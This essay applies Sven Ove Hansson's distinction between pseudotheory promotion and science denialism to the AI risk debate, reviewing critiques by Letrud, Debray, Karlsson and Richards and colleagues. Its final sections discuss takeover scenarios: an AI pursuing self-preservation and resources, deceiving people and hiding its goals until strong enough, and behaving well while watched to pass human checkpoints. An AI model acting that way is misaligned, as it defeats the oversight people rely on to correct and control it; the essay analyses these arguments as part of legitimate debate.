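# Pseudotheory promotion and science denialism: Hansson's distinction applied to the AI risk debate

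## What Hansson counts as pseudoscience

Some critics of the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe call it pseudoscience, meaning a theory promoted without good evidence. Some defenders of the idea reply that the critics are science deniers, who reject well-supported findings.

The debate is about AI risk, the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Risk proponents think this risk is serious enough to act on now. Risk critics think it is negligible or unfounded, or that the arguments for it are bad. "Pseudoscience" and "science denial" can both be used merely as insults, so we need a definition of each to check whether the accusation is true.

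Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has worked on such a definition since the 1990s. His definition suits this debate because it covers both accusations. In *How connected are the major forms of irrationality?*, Hansson (2018) divided pseudoscience into two forms. Pseudotheory promotion mainly aims to advance a theory of its own, such as homeopathy. Science denialism mainly aims to fight an established theory or branch of science, such as climate science. We have to know whether a claim is pseudoscience before we can ask which form it belongs to.

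### The three criteria

Hansson's present definition dates from a 2013 book chapter and applies to single statements. Hansson repeated it in *Disciplines, Doctrines, and Deviant Science* (2020), a reply to his critic Kåre Letrud. A statement is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets all three of these criteria:

1. Scientific domain: it concerns an issue "within the domains of science in the broad sense".
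2. Unreliability: it is so unreliable that nobody can trust it at all.
3. Deviant doctrine: it belongs to a doctrine whose major proponents try to give the impression that the doctrine represents "the most reliable knowledge on its subject matter".

"Science in the broad sense" covers more than the English word "science" usually does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025), Hansson prefers the scope of the German word *Wissenschaft*, which includes the humanities, because Holocaust deniers misrepresent history in much the same way as creationists misrepresent natural science. Most disputes about AI risk fall within this domain because they concern what machines can do, what they will be able to do, and whether their makers could stop them. How much danger a society should accept is a question of value, which Hansson separates from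 the search for facts.

Hansson's encyclopedia entry illustrates the other two criteria with three imaginary biochemists. The first performs an experiment and interprets it as showing that a particular protein has an essential role in muscle contraction, but her colleagues agree that the result is an artefact of experimental error. The second performs one sloppy experiment after another and each time concludes that a particular protein has a role in muscle contraction that other scientists do not accept. The third is sloppy in several areas. She performs the same failed experiment as the first, and much of her other work is equally poor, but she does not promote any unorthodox theory.

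All three biochemists work on scientific questions, and nobody should rely on any of their results, so the first two criteria don't separate them. According to Hansson's entry, common usage nevertheless treats only the second biochemist's work as pseudoscience and the rest as bad science. Unlike the others, she has a deviant doctrine, which she keeps promoting. The third biochemist isn't a pseudoscientist, even though she may well do more damage to her field in total.

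The same criterion excludes ordinary fraud from pseudoscience. Researchers who invent data to further their careers are dishonest and unreliable, but they have no deviant doctrine to defend. They usually want their data to agree with accepted theory, because a surprising result invites other people to check it.

An early version of Hansson's third criterion, from 1996, required proponents to present their doctrine as scientific, which left out people who reject science altogether. A preacher who says that science cannot be trusted and denies that humans share ancestors with other primates does not present himself as a scientist, but he does claim to know better than biologists. Hansson therefore replaced the claim to be scientific with the claim to have the most reliable knowledge, which is what science aims to provide. The change matters for the AI risk debate, which takes place largely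 in books, essays and interviews, because a writer who makes no claim to be doing science can still meet the criterion.

Under Hansson's definition, a correct account of the structure of DNA is not pseudoscientific even if it appears in a creationist book, because the account is reliable. A mistaken account of DNA in an otherwise sound chemistry book is a mistake but not pseudoscience. A reader therefore has to judge a statement and the doctrine around it separately.

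### Doctrines, disciplines and hypotheses

Letrud argued in 2019 that Hansson should have defined whole pseudosciences rather than pseudoscientific statements, because assessing statements one at a time is tedious and a definition of a whole pseudoscience would let us dismiss many at once. He proposed to call an epistemic discipline (a field of study that aims at knowledge) a pseudoscience if enough of its core statements are utterly unreliable. A core statement is one that a person cannot reject and still count as a supporter of the discipline.

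Hansson conceded that he should have defined "a pseudoscience" earlier, and did so in his reply. By his definition, a doctrine is a pseudoscience if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must include at least one statement that lies in the scientific domain and is too unreliable to trust at all. Second, its major proponents must try to create the impression that it represents the most reliable knowledge on its subject. He calls the second condition the criterion of pretence.

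Hansson did not accept that a definition of pseudoscience should be about disciplines. Some disciplines are defined only by their subject area. Biology is the study of living organisms, so a text that denies that mushrooms evolved is still a biological text, although a misguided one. If biologists make false claims, other people can do biology without making them. Other disciplines include a doctrine. Homeopathy includes the belief that repeated dilution and shaking make a drug stronger, and anyone who drops this belief has stopped doing homeopathy. Such a discipline is a pseudoscience if its doctrine is one. A subject area cannot be a pseudoscience, because studying it does not commit anyone to a particular claim.

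A discipline's name does not always show whether it is an area of study or a doctrine. Hansson's example is Biblical archaeology. If the term means archaeology in the regions and periods that the Bible describes, it names only an area of study. But many people in the field have traditionally assumed that the biblical narratives are historically true and fitted their finds to them, which makes it a doctrine that critics can call pseudoscientific.

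Hansson's test can be applied to "AI safety" in a similar way, although he does not discuss AI in his reply to Letrud or in the encyclopedia entry. If the term means research on how to keep AI systems from doing harm, it names an area. A person can work in that area and think that the danger of human extinction is close to zero, just as a person can write about mushrooms and reject evolution. On this reading, "AI safety is a pseudoscience" cannot be true, whatever mistakes individual researchers make. If the term is used for work that takes a coming catastrophe for granted, as traditional Biblical archaeologists did the narratives, there is a doctrine to examine, and anyone who calls it pseudoscience has to say which statements belong to it and who teaches them.

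If the risk critics are right and no AI system will ever escape human control, a field that studied only such escapes would have nothing to study. Hansson calls a science with an empty set of objects a "vacu-science". Astrology without the assumption that the stars affect human lives would be one. Such a field would waste money, but it would not be pseudoscience so long as nobody in it taught that its objects exist.

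An accusation of denialism must likewise be directed at a doctrine rather than an area, so a doctrine within computer science can be a form of science denial, but computer science itself cannot. Hansson gives the example of vaccine denialism, which makes false claims on medical subjects but is not a discipline of its own. He also warns against sparing a doctrine because its defenders hold academic titles. In 1998–1999, he and Per Sandin surveyed pseudoscience at Swedish universities and found, among other things, a geologist who taught university courses in dowsing.

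A doctrine also differs from a hypothesis. Hansson uses the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of a doctrine as something "taught or laid down as true" about a subject. People propose a hypothesis so that it can be tested, and they should not fully believe it before then. The same statement can be either, depending on how people hold it. If the second biochemist had offered her idea about the protein as a guess, and dropped it when careful experiments went against it, it would have been a failed hypothesis. One person can hold the statement "a sufficiently capable AI system would escape human control" as a hypothesis and another can hold it as a doctrine, and the same is true of its denial.

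Hansson also rejected Letrud's advice to concentrate on core statements. He argued that this may be efficient as an intellectual exercise but does not work for informing the public. Homeopaths rarely approach customers with the theory of extreme dilution. Instead, they say that a particular remedy has helped people. One such remedy, "Berlin Wall", is made by mixing a small piece of the wall with lactose and diluting it one part to a hundred, two hundred times, until no molecule of the wall remains. Homeopaths disagree about whether it works, so it is not part of the core, yet claims like this attract customers. Climate science denialists likewise win followers with many specific false claims, which climate scientists have to answer one by one.

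This seems right about public argument, but as part of a definition, Hansson's phrase "at least one statement" is easy to satisfy. A large body of teaching may contain one hopeless statement at its edges, while its proponents sincerely and even correctly present the whole as the best knowledge available. Read literally, the definition would make that teaching a pseudoscience. In the encyclopedia entry, Hansson suggests the stricter criterion that a pseudoscientific doctrine plausibly has pseudoscientific statements as its core or defining claims. This criterion is fairer for a debate in which each side can easily find a silly remark by somebody on the other. It applies Letrud's notion of a core to doctrines, where Hansson himself says the notion belongs.

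Letrud's second complaint was that the definition covers ordinary bad science. Hansson answered that low reliability alone never makes something pseudoscience. A scientist who publishes a series of worthless measurements because of a broken instrument has made a mistake that other scientists can correct. Pseudoscience involves sustained promotion of a teaching that lacks scientific legitimacy, and its defenders resist correction. He thinks this resistance makes pseudoscience more dangerous than other bad science, because the main strength of science is its capacity to improve itself.

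### Why reliability, and who judges it

The best-known test for telling science from pseudoscience is Karl Popper's. He held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it could conflict with some possible observation. Hansson's reasons for not using this test matter here because people often call claims about AI risk unfalsifiable.

Hansson mainly objects that Popper's falsifiability criterion misclassifies the standard cases. Astrology is falsifiable, and it has failed when researchers tested it. In the encyclopedia entry, Hansson notes that several critics have made the general point that the typical pseudoscience has already been refuted, but its followers persist anyway. Popper knew of this criticism and replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a falsification. That reply is sensible, but it moves the question from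 the theory's logical form to its followers' behaviour, which is closer to Hansson's own position.

Hansson's second reason is that any specific test of quality, such as falsifiability or the ability to solve puzzles, has limited application, because scientific methods differ between fields and change over time. Randomised trials and blinding are essential in medicine today, but historians have little use for them. Hansson therefore refers only to a general lack of reliability and leaves open how specialists in each field establish it. Lacking other scientific virtues does not make work pseudoscience. Someone who collects many water samples from one lake where nothing interesting varies, instead of sampling several lakes, may be doing poor environmental science, but it isn't pseudoscience if the measurements are reliable.

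Reliability is also different from truth. Debray (2023), in *La définition de la pseudoscience chez Sven Ove Hansson*, points out that choosing reliability as the criterion lets Hansson include claims that are true but held for bad reasons. A clairvoyant's correct prediction is still worthless as knowledge if it came from a crystal ball. So whether or not an AI catastrophe happens, the outcome would not show that all the predictors or critics who turned out to be right had good grounds for their views.

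If a claim's reliability is judged by present knowledge, the verdict on it can change. Hansson's example is Newton's theory of gravity, which was excellent science in the nineteenth century. Somebody who claims today that it is valid, and not merely a very useful approximation, is making a pseudoscientific claim. Physicists have since found good reasons to reject the theory as an exact account, and a scientific standpoint has to accept well-grounded rejections. In *Scientific Expertise is Needed to Identify Pseudoscience* (2024), he builds this into the definition of a science by tying it to the most reliable information currently available. Any verdict on a claim about AI therefore needs a date. A confident statement about what machines cannot do may have been respectable ten years ago and be indefensible now. Hansson also allows that a statement once pseudoscientific may cease to be so,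 though this is less common.

Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, blames part of the confusion about who can decide what counts as pseudoscience on the word "demarcation", which Popper introduced for the task. The word originally referred to marking borders between countries. Once surveyors have put up the markers, anybody can see which country a stone lies in, without any expertise. Philosophers who think in these terms look for a criterion that they can apply themselves without knowing the subject. Popper's criterion is of this kind because it depends on the logical form of sentences, which can be checked with skill in logic alone.

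Hansson compares identifying pseudoscience to diagnosing a disease. Most of us know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialised physician can find it hard to tell whether a given patient has one. Similarly, philosophers can define pseudoscience, and the same definition can serve for every field, but a particular claim is for people who know the science concerned to judge. If the claim is about chemical reactions, chemists have to say whether it is reasonable.

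This division of labour is convincing for chemistry, where it is clear who the chemists are. It works less well where a doctrine has its own experts. Nobody knows more about homeopathic remedies than homeopaths do, but Hansson obviously does not want them to decide whether homeopathy is pseudoscience. He can avoid this because he treats the sciences and the humanities as one community of knowledge disciplines, whose members rely on each other's results. A homeopath's claim about a drug is also a claim about chemistry and medicine, so chemists and physicians can assess it. For AI risk, it is unclear who the corresponding specialists are, and Hansson's definition cannot be applied until somebody has identified them.

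The border metaphor also misleads by suggesting a sharp line, when scientific quality comes in degrees. Hansson expects difficult cases that are neither proper science nor outright pseudoscience. He thinks the distinction is still useful, just as it is useful to distinguish well-written texts from badly written ones despite borderline cases. A claim about AI may well turn out to be such a case, and anyone assessing it honestly would then have to say so.

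### Debray's counterexamples

Stéphanie Debray, a philosopher at the University of Lorraine, makes the most direct challenge to the 2013 definition. She sets aside Letrud's complaints and asks whether the definition fits the clearest cases. She argues, using homeopathy as her example, that the definition is both too broad and too narrow.

In Debray's first counterexample, a person says science has proved that homeopathic pellets work better than a placebo under certain conditions, so they can be an alternative to other medicines. Practically everyone would call this pseudoscience. But the speaker does not oppose conventional medicine or say that homeopathy is better. Debray concludes that the statement does not meet Hansson's third criterion, which requires a claim to the *most* reliable knowledge, because the speaker claims only reliable knowledge. Many followers of homeopathy and other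 alternative therapies make equally modest claims.

In Debray's second example, a scientist falsifies a study, perhaps for money, and concludes that homeopathy beats a placebo and causes fewer complications than the usual treatment. This conclusion falls within the domain of science, cannot be trusted, and supports the superiority of a deviant doctrine. It seems to meet all three criteria, even though it is fraud, which Hansson wanted to keep separate from pseudoscience. Debray adds that replacing "the most reliable knowledge" with "reliable knowledge" would resolve her first example but not the second.

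The first example is weaker than it looks, because Hansson's criterion concerns the impression that the *major proponents* try to create, and a modest follower is not necessarily one of them. If the leading homeopaths present their doctrine as the best knowledge on the subject, the modest follower's statement is part of that doctrine and so meets the criterion. Debray's point holds only where the leading figures are modest too. That can happen, and she says it does in several of the fields Hansson lists.

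The scientist in the second example commits fraud in support of a pseudoscience, so the two categories overlap. This overlap is not obviously a defect. Hansson's argument for excluding fraud from pseudoscience concerned people who fake results that agree with accepted theory, whereas this scientist fakes results that contradict it. In his 2025 article, Hansson says it is an open question how far pseudoscience can coincide with fraud, honest mistakes and other failures.

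Debray ends with ten requirements for a good definition. The last is that it should leave no grey zone, which Hansson cannot accept if scientific quality comes in degrees. But he credits her comparison of the approaches with showing him how important the difference is between a demarcation and a definition.

For accusations of pseudoscience in the AI risk debate, the most important part of Hansson's definition is that a doctrine must be presented as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. A risk proponent who says that catastrophe is possible and worth studying does not claim to have the most reliable knowledge, and neither does a risk critic who says that the evidence so far is thin. To support an accusation against either side, the accuser has to identify the doctrine's major proponents and show from their own words, not those of an overconfident follower, that they present it as the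 best knowledge available.

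## Pseudotheory promotion and science denialism compared

An accuser who has shown that a doctrine is pseudoscience still has to say whether it is pseudotheory promotion or science denialism. Hansson (2016) compared the two forms at length in *Vetenskapsförnekarna* ("The science deniers"), written for the Swedish magazine *Folkvett*. He then made the argument in English in *Science denial as a form of pseudoscience* (2017). By then, researchers had been discussing science denial for ten to fifteen years, mainly out of frustration at the influence of "climate sceptics" on American politics. They had rarely consulted the much larger literature on pseudoscience, and Hansson wanted to connect the two.

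Denialists mainly aim to attack established science, while promoters of a pseudotheory contradict it only where their own theory requires it. Hansson's examples of pseudotheories include homeopathy, astrology, iridology (diagnosing illness from the iris of the eye), and the theory that astronauts from other worlds visited the Earth in ancient times. His examples of denialism include denial of climate science, the Holocaust, relativity theory, and the fact that HIV causes AIDS.

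Hansson remarked in his reply to Letrud that denialists often have little to put in place of what they attack. Among the arguments he collected from climate science denialists, one is that the measured rise in temperature is an error caused by local effects in built-up areas, and another is that changes in the sun caused the rise. Both are directed against climate science, but together they don't form a theory of the climate, because if the first were right, there would be no warming for the sun to have caused.

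Some doctrines combine the two forms. Scientology is mainly a pseudotheory, but scientologists have also developed an unusually aggressive denialism to promote the solutions they sell for psychiatric problems. They reject all psychiatry, including treatments with well-documented benefits. Creationism began as a pseudotheory, a fundamentalist reading of the biblical creation story. Its followers went on to attack the theory of evolution, which led them to construct further pseudotheories, including "intelligent design", to support their reading. Despite this origin, Hansson classifies creationism as mainly denialism because creationists today spend most of their effort trying to refute evolution.

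Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City College of New York, described Hansson's 2017 paper in a magazine column, *Science Denialism Is a Form of Pseudoscience* (2021). He sees pseudotheory promotion and science denialism as the ends of a continuum and thinks the same set of claims can belong to both. Hansson agrees that there is no sharp line but thinks most doctrines belong mainly to one form.

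### Four failings of science denialism

To find out what characterises denialism, Hansson chose three cases that researchers had already studied closely. Denial of relativity theory peaked in the 1930s. Denial of evolution is much older, but its modern version, which avoids openly religious arguments, became prominent in the 1960s. Denial of climate science grew rapidly in the 1980s. Hansson found the same four failings in all three cases.

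**Handpicked examples.** Most fields have some data that, taken alone, point away from the conclusion that the evidence as a whole supports. Climate science denialists often start their temperature graphs in 1998, an unusually warm year. These graphs show much less warming than has occurred, even if every number on them is correct. Creationists similarly misuse quotations. Biologists criticise each other's views on how evolution took place, and creationists shorten their remarks until they seem to doubt that it took place at all. Hansson compares this to using historians' disagreements about the fighting in Flanders in 1917 to argue that the First World War never happened.

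**Neglect of refuting information.** In the eighteenth century, the Swiss physicist Georges-Louis Le Sage proposed that gravity comes from many small, invisible particles pressing on objects. His theory avoided Newton's idea that bodies act on each other at a distance, which many people find hard to accept. Hansson thinks it was probably a respectable hypothesis at the time, but critics produced devastating objections in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, amateur researchers who wanted to refute Einstein nevertheless put great effort into developing the theory and ignored the objections.

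The historian Spencer Weart calls arguments that return after being refuted "zombie arguments". In 2016 the website Skeptical Science had replies to 193 such arguments about the climate. Hansson thinks they survive largely because denialists publish outside peer-reviewed journals, whose reviewers would reject these arguments. Denialists often complain that the journals discriminate against them. Hansson answers that the journals hold them to the same standards as everybody else.

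**Deviant standards of evidence.** Scientists expect strong evidence for new claims, but not certainty, which empirical research cannot provide. Denialists demand evidence that nobody could supply. Creationists have asked for experiments that show a new species arising, which would take unreasonably long in organisms that reproduce slowly. Biologists have produced new species of fruit flies, which reproduce quickly, but creationists replied that these were not new species. They had also invented their own concept of a species, the "created kind", designed so that nobody could ever show that a new one had arisen.

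Denialists usually find it hard to convince the public that their view is the only one worth considering, so many create a fake controversy by claiming that scientists are divided. People then only have to accept that the denialists' view is a reasonable one. American creationists at first wanted schools to teach only their doctrine on the origin of species. After the US Supreme Court found an Arkansas law against teaching evolution unconstitutional in 1968, they began to ask for "equal time" instead. Ronald Reagan supported them in his 1980 presidential campaign. Climate science denialists wanted equal time in the media, and American journalists began to "balance" climate scientists against their opponents around 1995. Hansson points out that when NASA reports on a flight around the Earth, no journalist invites the Flat Earth Society to offer a different explanation. He thinks the scientific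 case for inviting creationists is equally weak.

A controversy is fake only if the specialists agree. Where they don't, Hansson's encyclopedia entry recommends that journalists report and explain the disagreement. So a person who says experts are divided about AI risk may be describing a real controversy, and we can't tell without finding out what the experts think.

### What separates the two forms

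Pigliucci presents all four failings as typical of pseudoscience in general, but Hansson's Swedish article separates them. Handpicked examples and neglect of refuting information are very common in both forms, so only the other two failings help us tell the forms apart.

Denialists usually raise the standard of evidence for the theory they oppose, whereas promoters of a pseudotheory lower it for their own. Homeopaths, herbalists and chiropractors claim that their therapies work, based on data too weak for such claims to be accepted in medical science. The difference is one of emphasis, because some denialists do both. Hansson observes that climate science denialists exaggerate the possible errors in the evidence against them and uncritically accept all sorts of claims in their own favour. One can find such a double standard by comparing what a person demands of his opponents' evidence with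 what he accepts from his allies.

The two forms differ more clearly in their use of fake controversies. Homeopaths and practitioners of anthroposophic medicine, which is based on Rudolf Steiner's teachings, generally avoid conflict with scientists and say their work is fully compatible with medical science. Denialists would gain nothing by saying this, because they want the public to see a conflict. The contrast isn't perfect, since Hansson's encyclopedia entry also mentions that homeopaths tend to waver between opposing science and claiming to represent the best of it. But even when homeopaths oppose science, they aren't claiming that chemists disagree among themselves about molecules.

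Hansson also looked for a trait common among pseudotheories but absent from denialism, and found one in deference to a founder. Followers of homeopathy almost never question Samuel Hahnemann. Steiner has the same standing in anthroposophy, L. Ron Hubbard in scientology and Maharishi Mahesh Yogi in transcendental meditation. Hansson found no equally developed deference among denialists. He adds that many pseudotheories have no such figure either, so we can't infer much from the absence of one.

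In one of Hansson's older lists of criteria, deference is the belief that some people have a special ability to determine what is true and that everyone else has to accept their judgement. Biologists admire Darwin without believing this of him. To show deference rather than just admiration among risk proponents or risk critics, an accuser would need to find people who treat a leading figure's word as settling a factual question.

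Pigliucci mentions that Hansson also lists ten social marks of pseudoscience, and discusses several of them. Proponents often lack relevant expertise, believe in conspiracies, appeal to the public over the heads of experts, and attack scientists personally. Petitions against climate science, for example, have listed dentists as scientists. These marks are reasons for suspicion, but none of them shows that a claim is unreliable, because someone without relevant expertise can still be right.

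Pigliucci adds that individual scientists also handpick examples and ignore awkward evidence. He thinks science differs in that the scientific community as a whole mostly keeps such habits in check. If he is right, one misleading graph by a well-known risk proponent or risk critic proves little about the doctrine. It would be stronger evidence if others who share that person's view kept using the graph after someone had explained what was wrong with it.

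### Why open questions matter

Hansson's examples come from subjects on which scientists know a great deal. On a question that nobody has settled, people can still promote a pseudotheory, but there is no established finding for them to deny. Hansson does not draw this consequence himself, but it follows from his definitions.

Denialism requires an established finding. A physicist who doubted relativity theory in 1905, when Einstein first published it, was not a denialist because there was still little evidence to reject, whereas someone with the same doubts today has to reject a century of evidence. *Science Denial*, a review article on psychological research into the subject, defines science denial as the dismissal of well-established evidence, or of the scientific method itself. Because of the word "established", people can withhold belief from new or little-studied findings without counting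 as deniers.

An unfounded theory doesn't need an established finding to oppose, so it can spread even on questions science hasn't answered. Suppose a man teaches that exactly 4,112 planets in our galaxy have intelligent inhabitants, and claims to know this from a dream. Astronomers can't refute him with the right number because nobody knows it, but nobody has any reason to trust his number either.

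Whether his teaching is pseudoscience depends on how we word the criterion of unreliability. In Hansson's usual definition, a claim meets the criterion if it is so unreliable that it "cannot at all be trusted". The dreamer's claim obviously meets it. In the encyclopedia entry, Hansson also considers a different wording, that the claim is "at variance with the most reliable knowledge about its subject matter". If we take this wording literally, the dreamer's claim does not meet the criterion, because there is no knowledge of the number for it to conflict with.

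Someone could reply that the most reliable knowledge about the number is that nobody knows it, which the dreamer contradicts by claiming to know. I think this reply works, but only against someone who claims to know. If the dreamer offered 4,112 as a guess, he would contradict nobody, but he would also have no doctrine.

The two wordings can also give different results on a settled question. Newton's theory of gravity is at variance with the best current physics, but engineers rely on it every day, so it is hard to call it completely untrustworthy. The second wording is therefore more lenient than the first on questions science has not answered, and stricter on claims that are nearly right. Accusers in the AI risk debate should say which wording they are using, especially when discussing systems that nobody has built yet.

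If it is an open question whether advanced AI systems would escape human control, a person who says that they would not is not a denialist on that point, because there is no finding to deny. The same is true of a person who says that they certainly would. But either person may still be promoting a pseudotheory if they teach their answer as the best knowledge available without reliable grounds for it.

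This protection has two limits. First, a broad open question can contain narrower questions that researchers have settled, and a person can be a denialist about those. Second, specialists may have established something about the uncertainty itself. If they agreed that the evidence does not rule out a certain danger, a person who ruled it out would be rejecting their finding. Anyone who accuses that person of denialism has to show that specialists agree the danger cannot be ruled out, not just that they disagree about how large it is.

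There is also a large middle ground between established and imaginary dangers. On environmental policy, Hansson writes that precautions may be legitimate when there is "valid but yet insufficient evidence" of a hazard. He distinguishes this from acting against an alleged hazard for which there is no valid evidence. Where some valid evidence exists, one person can ask for precautions and another can find the evidence too weak to justify their cost, without either engaging in pseudoscience. People who think AI risk is in this middle ground can disagree sharply about policy without promoting a pseudotheory or denying science.

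### Does denialism require hostility?

Hansson attributes a motive to denialists, but more strongly in some descriptions than in others. In the Swedish article, he wrote that hostility towards a theory or field *usually* drives them. Two years later, he described denialist doctrines as "primarily driven by a desire to fight down" some part of science. If hostility were a requirement, anyone who called a doctrine denialist would have to know how its proponents feel.

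Hostility only helps to classify a pseudoscience as science denialism or pseudotheory promotion. It is not one of the three criteria for pseudoscience, so a doctrine that meets all three is still pseudoscience even if nobody can prove that its proponents are hostile to anything.

Psychologists have found good reasons not to assume that people who reject scientific findings are hostile to science. *Science Denial* reports that some laypeople may sincerely believe that scientists haven't settled the matter, while others follow the political group they identify with or try to keep a frightening thought away. In an experiment by Feinberg and Willer that the review describes, people who believed that the world is just tended to play down how serious climate change is after reading dire messages about its injustices. Partly because denial need not come from hostility, the review treats it as a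 matter of degree and avoids classifying individuals as denialists.

Hostility to a theory is also not enough to make someone a science denialist. A scientist may detest a rival's theory and spend ten years trying to disprove it, but she is still doing science if her experiments are good and she gives up when the results support the theory.

The best evidence of motive comes from documents that were not meant for the public. A 1969 tobacco industry memo, quoted in Skeptical Science's *Give Science Denial the FLICC*, contains the sentence "Doubt is our product". Hansson cites a document leaked from the first Bush administration in 1990. The document advised against discussing whether global warming had occurred, because the administration would lose that debate in the eyes of the public, and recommended raising the many uncertainties instead. Hansson takes this as proof that denialists deliberately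 set unreasonable standards of evidence.

Even these documents show only that the tobacco companies aimed to stop the public from accepting a finding, not that they hated science. The companies wanted to sell cigarettes, and presumably they would have had no quarrel with medical researchers who had found smoking harmless. It is better to understand Hansson's "hostility" as what the proponents are trying to achieve, whatever they feel. This also fits his encyclopedia entry, which distinguishes the two forms by their main objective.

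People's aims are easier to demonstrate than their feelings, because aims show in what people do. In *Science and the Public*, Lewandowsky, Mann and colleagues used case studies to distinguish true scepticism from denial, and proposed guidelines for telling legitimate criticism from bad-faith harassment. Hansson's four failings suggest other things to check, such as whether critics drop an argument after it has been refuted, and whether they keep attacking the same target however often their arguments change.

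It can also help to ask what would be left of a doctrine if the finding in dispute had never existed, although this thought experiment is not Hansson's. Homeopaths would still have their remedies and a theory of how those remedies work without modern chemistry, but climate science denialists would have almost nothing to say without climate science. The test depends only on a doctrine's content, so we can apply it to writers on AI without guessing their motives. A critic's shares in an AI company or a proponent's job in AI safety may be a reason to check the evidence carefully, but we can't tell from either which form a doctrine takes.

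### Each side against each form

Either side in the AI risk debate could be guilty of either pseudotheory promotion or science denialism, so there are four possible accusations, of which people usually make two. Hansson developed the distinction for other subjects, and the table below applies it to AI risk. Each cell gives the kind of claim that would belong there if somebody taught it as the most reliable knowledge available.

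The two less familiar accusations are easy to misclassify. A confident theory that AI must be safe is a pseudotheory if the warning it contradicts is not an established finding, because its proponents are then offering their own unfounded theory about how machines will behave. It sounds like denial only because it contradicts a warning. Risk proponents would be denialists if they opposed a well-supported finding because it made AI look less dangerous.

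| | Pseudotheory promotion | Science denialism |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk proponents** | An unfounded theory that AI is certain to cause a catastrophe, or will cause one by a particular date | Rejection of an established finding that makes AI look less dangerous, such as a well-measured limit on what current systems can do |
| **Risk critics** | An unfounded theory that AI must be safe, for example because any sufficiently intelligent machine would share human values | Rejection of an established finding that makes AI look more dangerous, such as a well-measured ability or a well-documented failure of current systems |

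## The case that AI risk claims are a pseudotheory

The accusation is older than today's AI systems. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that critics dismissed the technological singularity, a predicted moment when self-improving machines far surpass human intelligence, as speculative and empirically unsound, "if not pseudo-scientific".

People who accuse risk proponents of pseudotheory promotion could argue as follows. Risk proponents predict an event that has never happened, from premises that nobody has measured. They defend the premises with analogies and thought experiments, and they state the conclusion as a percentage not based on data. They answer objections by saying that nobody has shown the catastrophe to be impossible. Then they ask governments to restrict a useful technology. In doing so, they lower the standard of evidence for their own theory, much as homeopaths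 do.

No single critic makes this whole case. Most call the claims unlikely, unsupported or unreliable without using the word "pseudoscience". The claims are about what machines will do, so they meet Hansson's first criterion. The dispute is about the other two: whether the claims are too unreliable to trust at all, and whether leading proponents still present them as the most reliable knowledge on the subject.

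### Karlsson's warning signs

Emil Karlsson did use the word, in *Harbingers of Doom*, a 2016 series of posts on the blog Debunking Denialism. He was reviewing *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that covers existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Karlsson used ten warning signs that Lilienfeld and Landfield published in 2008, rather than Hansson's criteria. The signs include unfalsifiable claims, jargon and lack of interest in peer review. The more of them a field shows, the more likely it is to be pseudoscience, although some real sciences show a few.

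Much of Karlsson's evidence is not about AI. His examples of unfalsifiable beliefs are cryonics (freezing people to revive them later), teleportation and uploading minds to computers. If one freezing technique fails, a believer can always hope for another. His example of a failure to correct errors is the Doomsday argument, which estimates how many humans will ever live from the number born so far. People were still defending it thirty years after its invention, though Häggström himself agrees with Karlsson that it is seriously flawed. None of this counts against AI risk, because a person can think cryonics is hopeless and still worry about AI.

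Five of his charges do concern AI, at least in part:

- Häggström reverses the burden of proof on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) and on its rapid self-improvement.
- Superintelligent robots are an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence.
- Häggström appeals to famous people who share his worries, such as Stephen Hawking.
- The field is full of jargon, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.
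- Its writers prefer blogs, books and think-tank papers to good scientific journals.

Karlsson concluded that cryonics, uploading and the Doomsday argument are almost certainly pseudoscience. He was much less sure about artificial general intelligence, which he expected to remain "a borderlands topic for quite some time".

Jargon, famous supporters and the place of publication don't make a claim unreliable. The complaint about journals is also out of date. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, all listed in the two main databases of academic journals. The charges that matter under Hansson's criteria are missing evidence and a reversed burden of proof.

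Häggström's later work contains an answer to both, whether or not he had Karlsson in mind. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström 2024) sets out three premises. The first is that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities needed to take over the world. The second is that they can do so in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless they take care to give the machine goals that agree with human values, it may develop very different goals and put those before human welfare.

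He argues for each premise instead of asking critics to disprove it. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude local search, and it would be strange if that process had found the best possible design. He relies on two theses about the machine's goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. He calls the premise about goals "not literally proven", but thinks it has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish.

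So Häggström accepts the burden of proof, and the remaining question is whether his arguments are good enough. Some of what Karlsson complained about is still present, though. Häggström writes that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, which suggests to him that they have no strong objections. He may be right about them, but their failure to answer the arguments well doesn't make the arguments sound.

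### How would an AI kill everyone?

Blake Richards of McGill University, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and two other researchers challenged a different part of the claim. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, their article in the magazine *Noema*, asked how a superintelligence would cause our extinction. It appeared after a May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

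Richards and colleagues first reject the analogy that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They find that AI currently does none of these to humans. People supply AI systems with energy, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without human labour. Automating all of this would take a long time, and each stage would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene.

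Richards and colleagues accept that full automation could end AI's need for people, so their argument depends on the checkpoints, where people would have to notice the danger in time and still be able to act on it.

Häggström's essay contains the best reply. An AI system without robots could deceive or persuade people into acting for it. If its goals conflicted with ours, it would have a reason to hide them until it was strong enough to win, so it could pass every checkpoint. Richards and colleagues foresee the manipulation and recommend tackling today's scams and misinformation. This would help, but it doesn't address a system that behaves well while people are watching.

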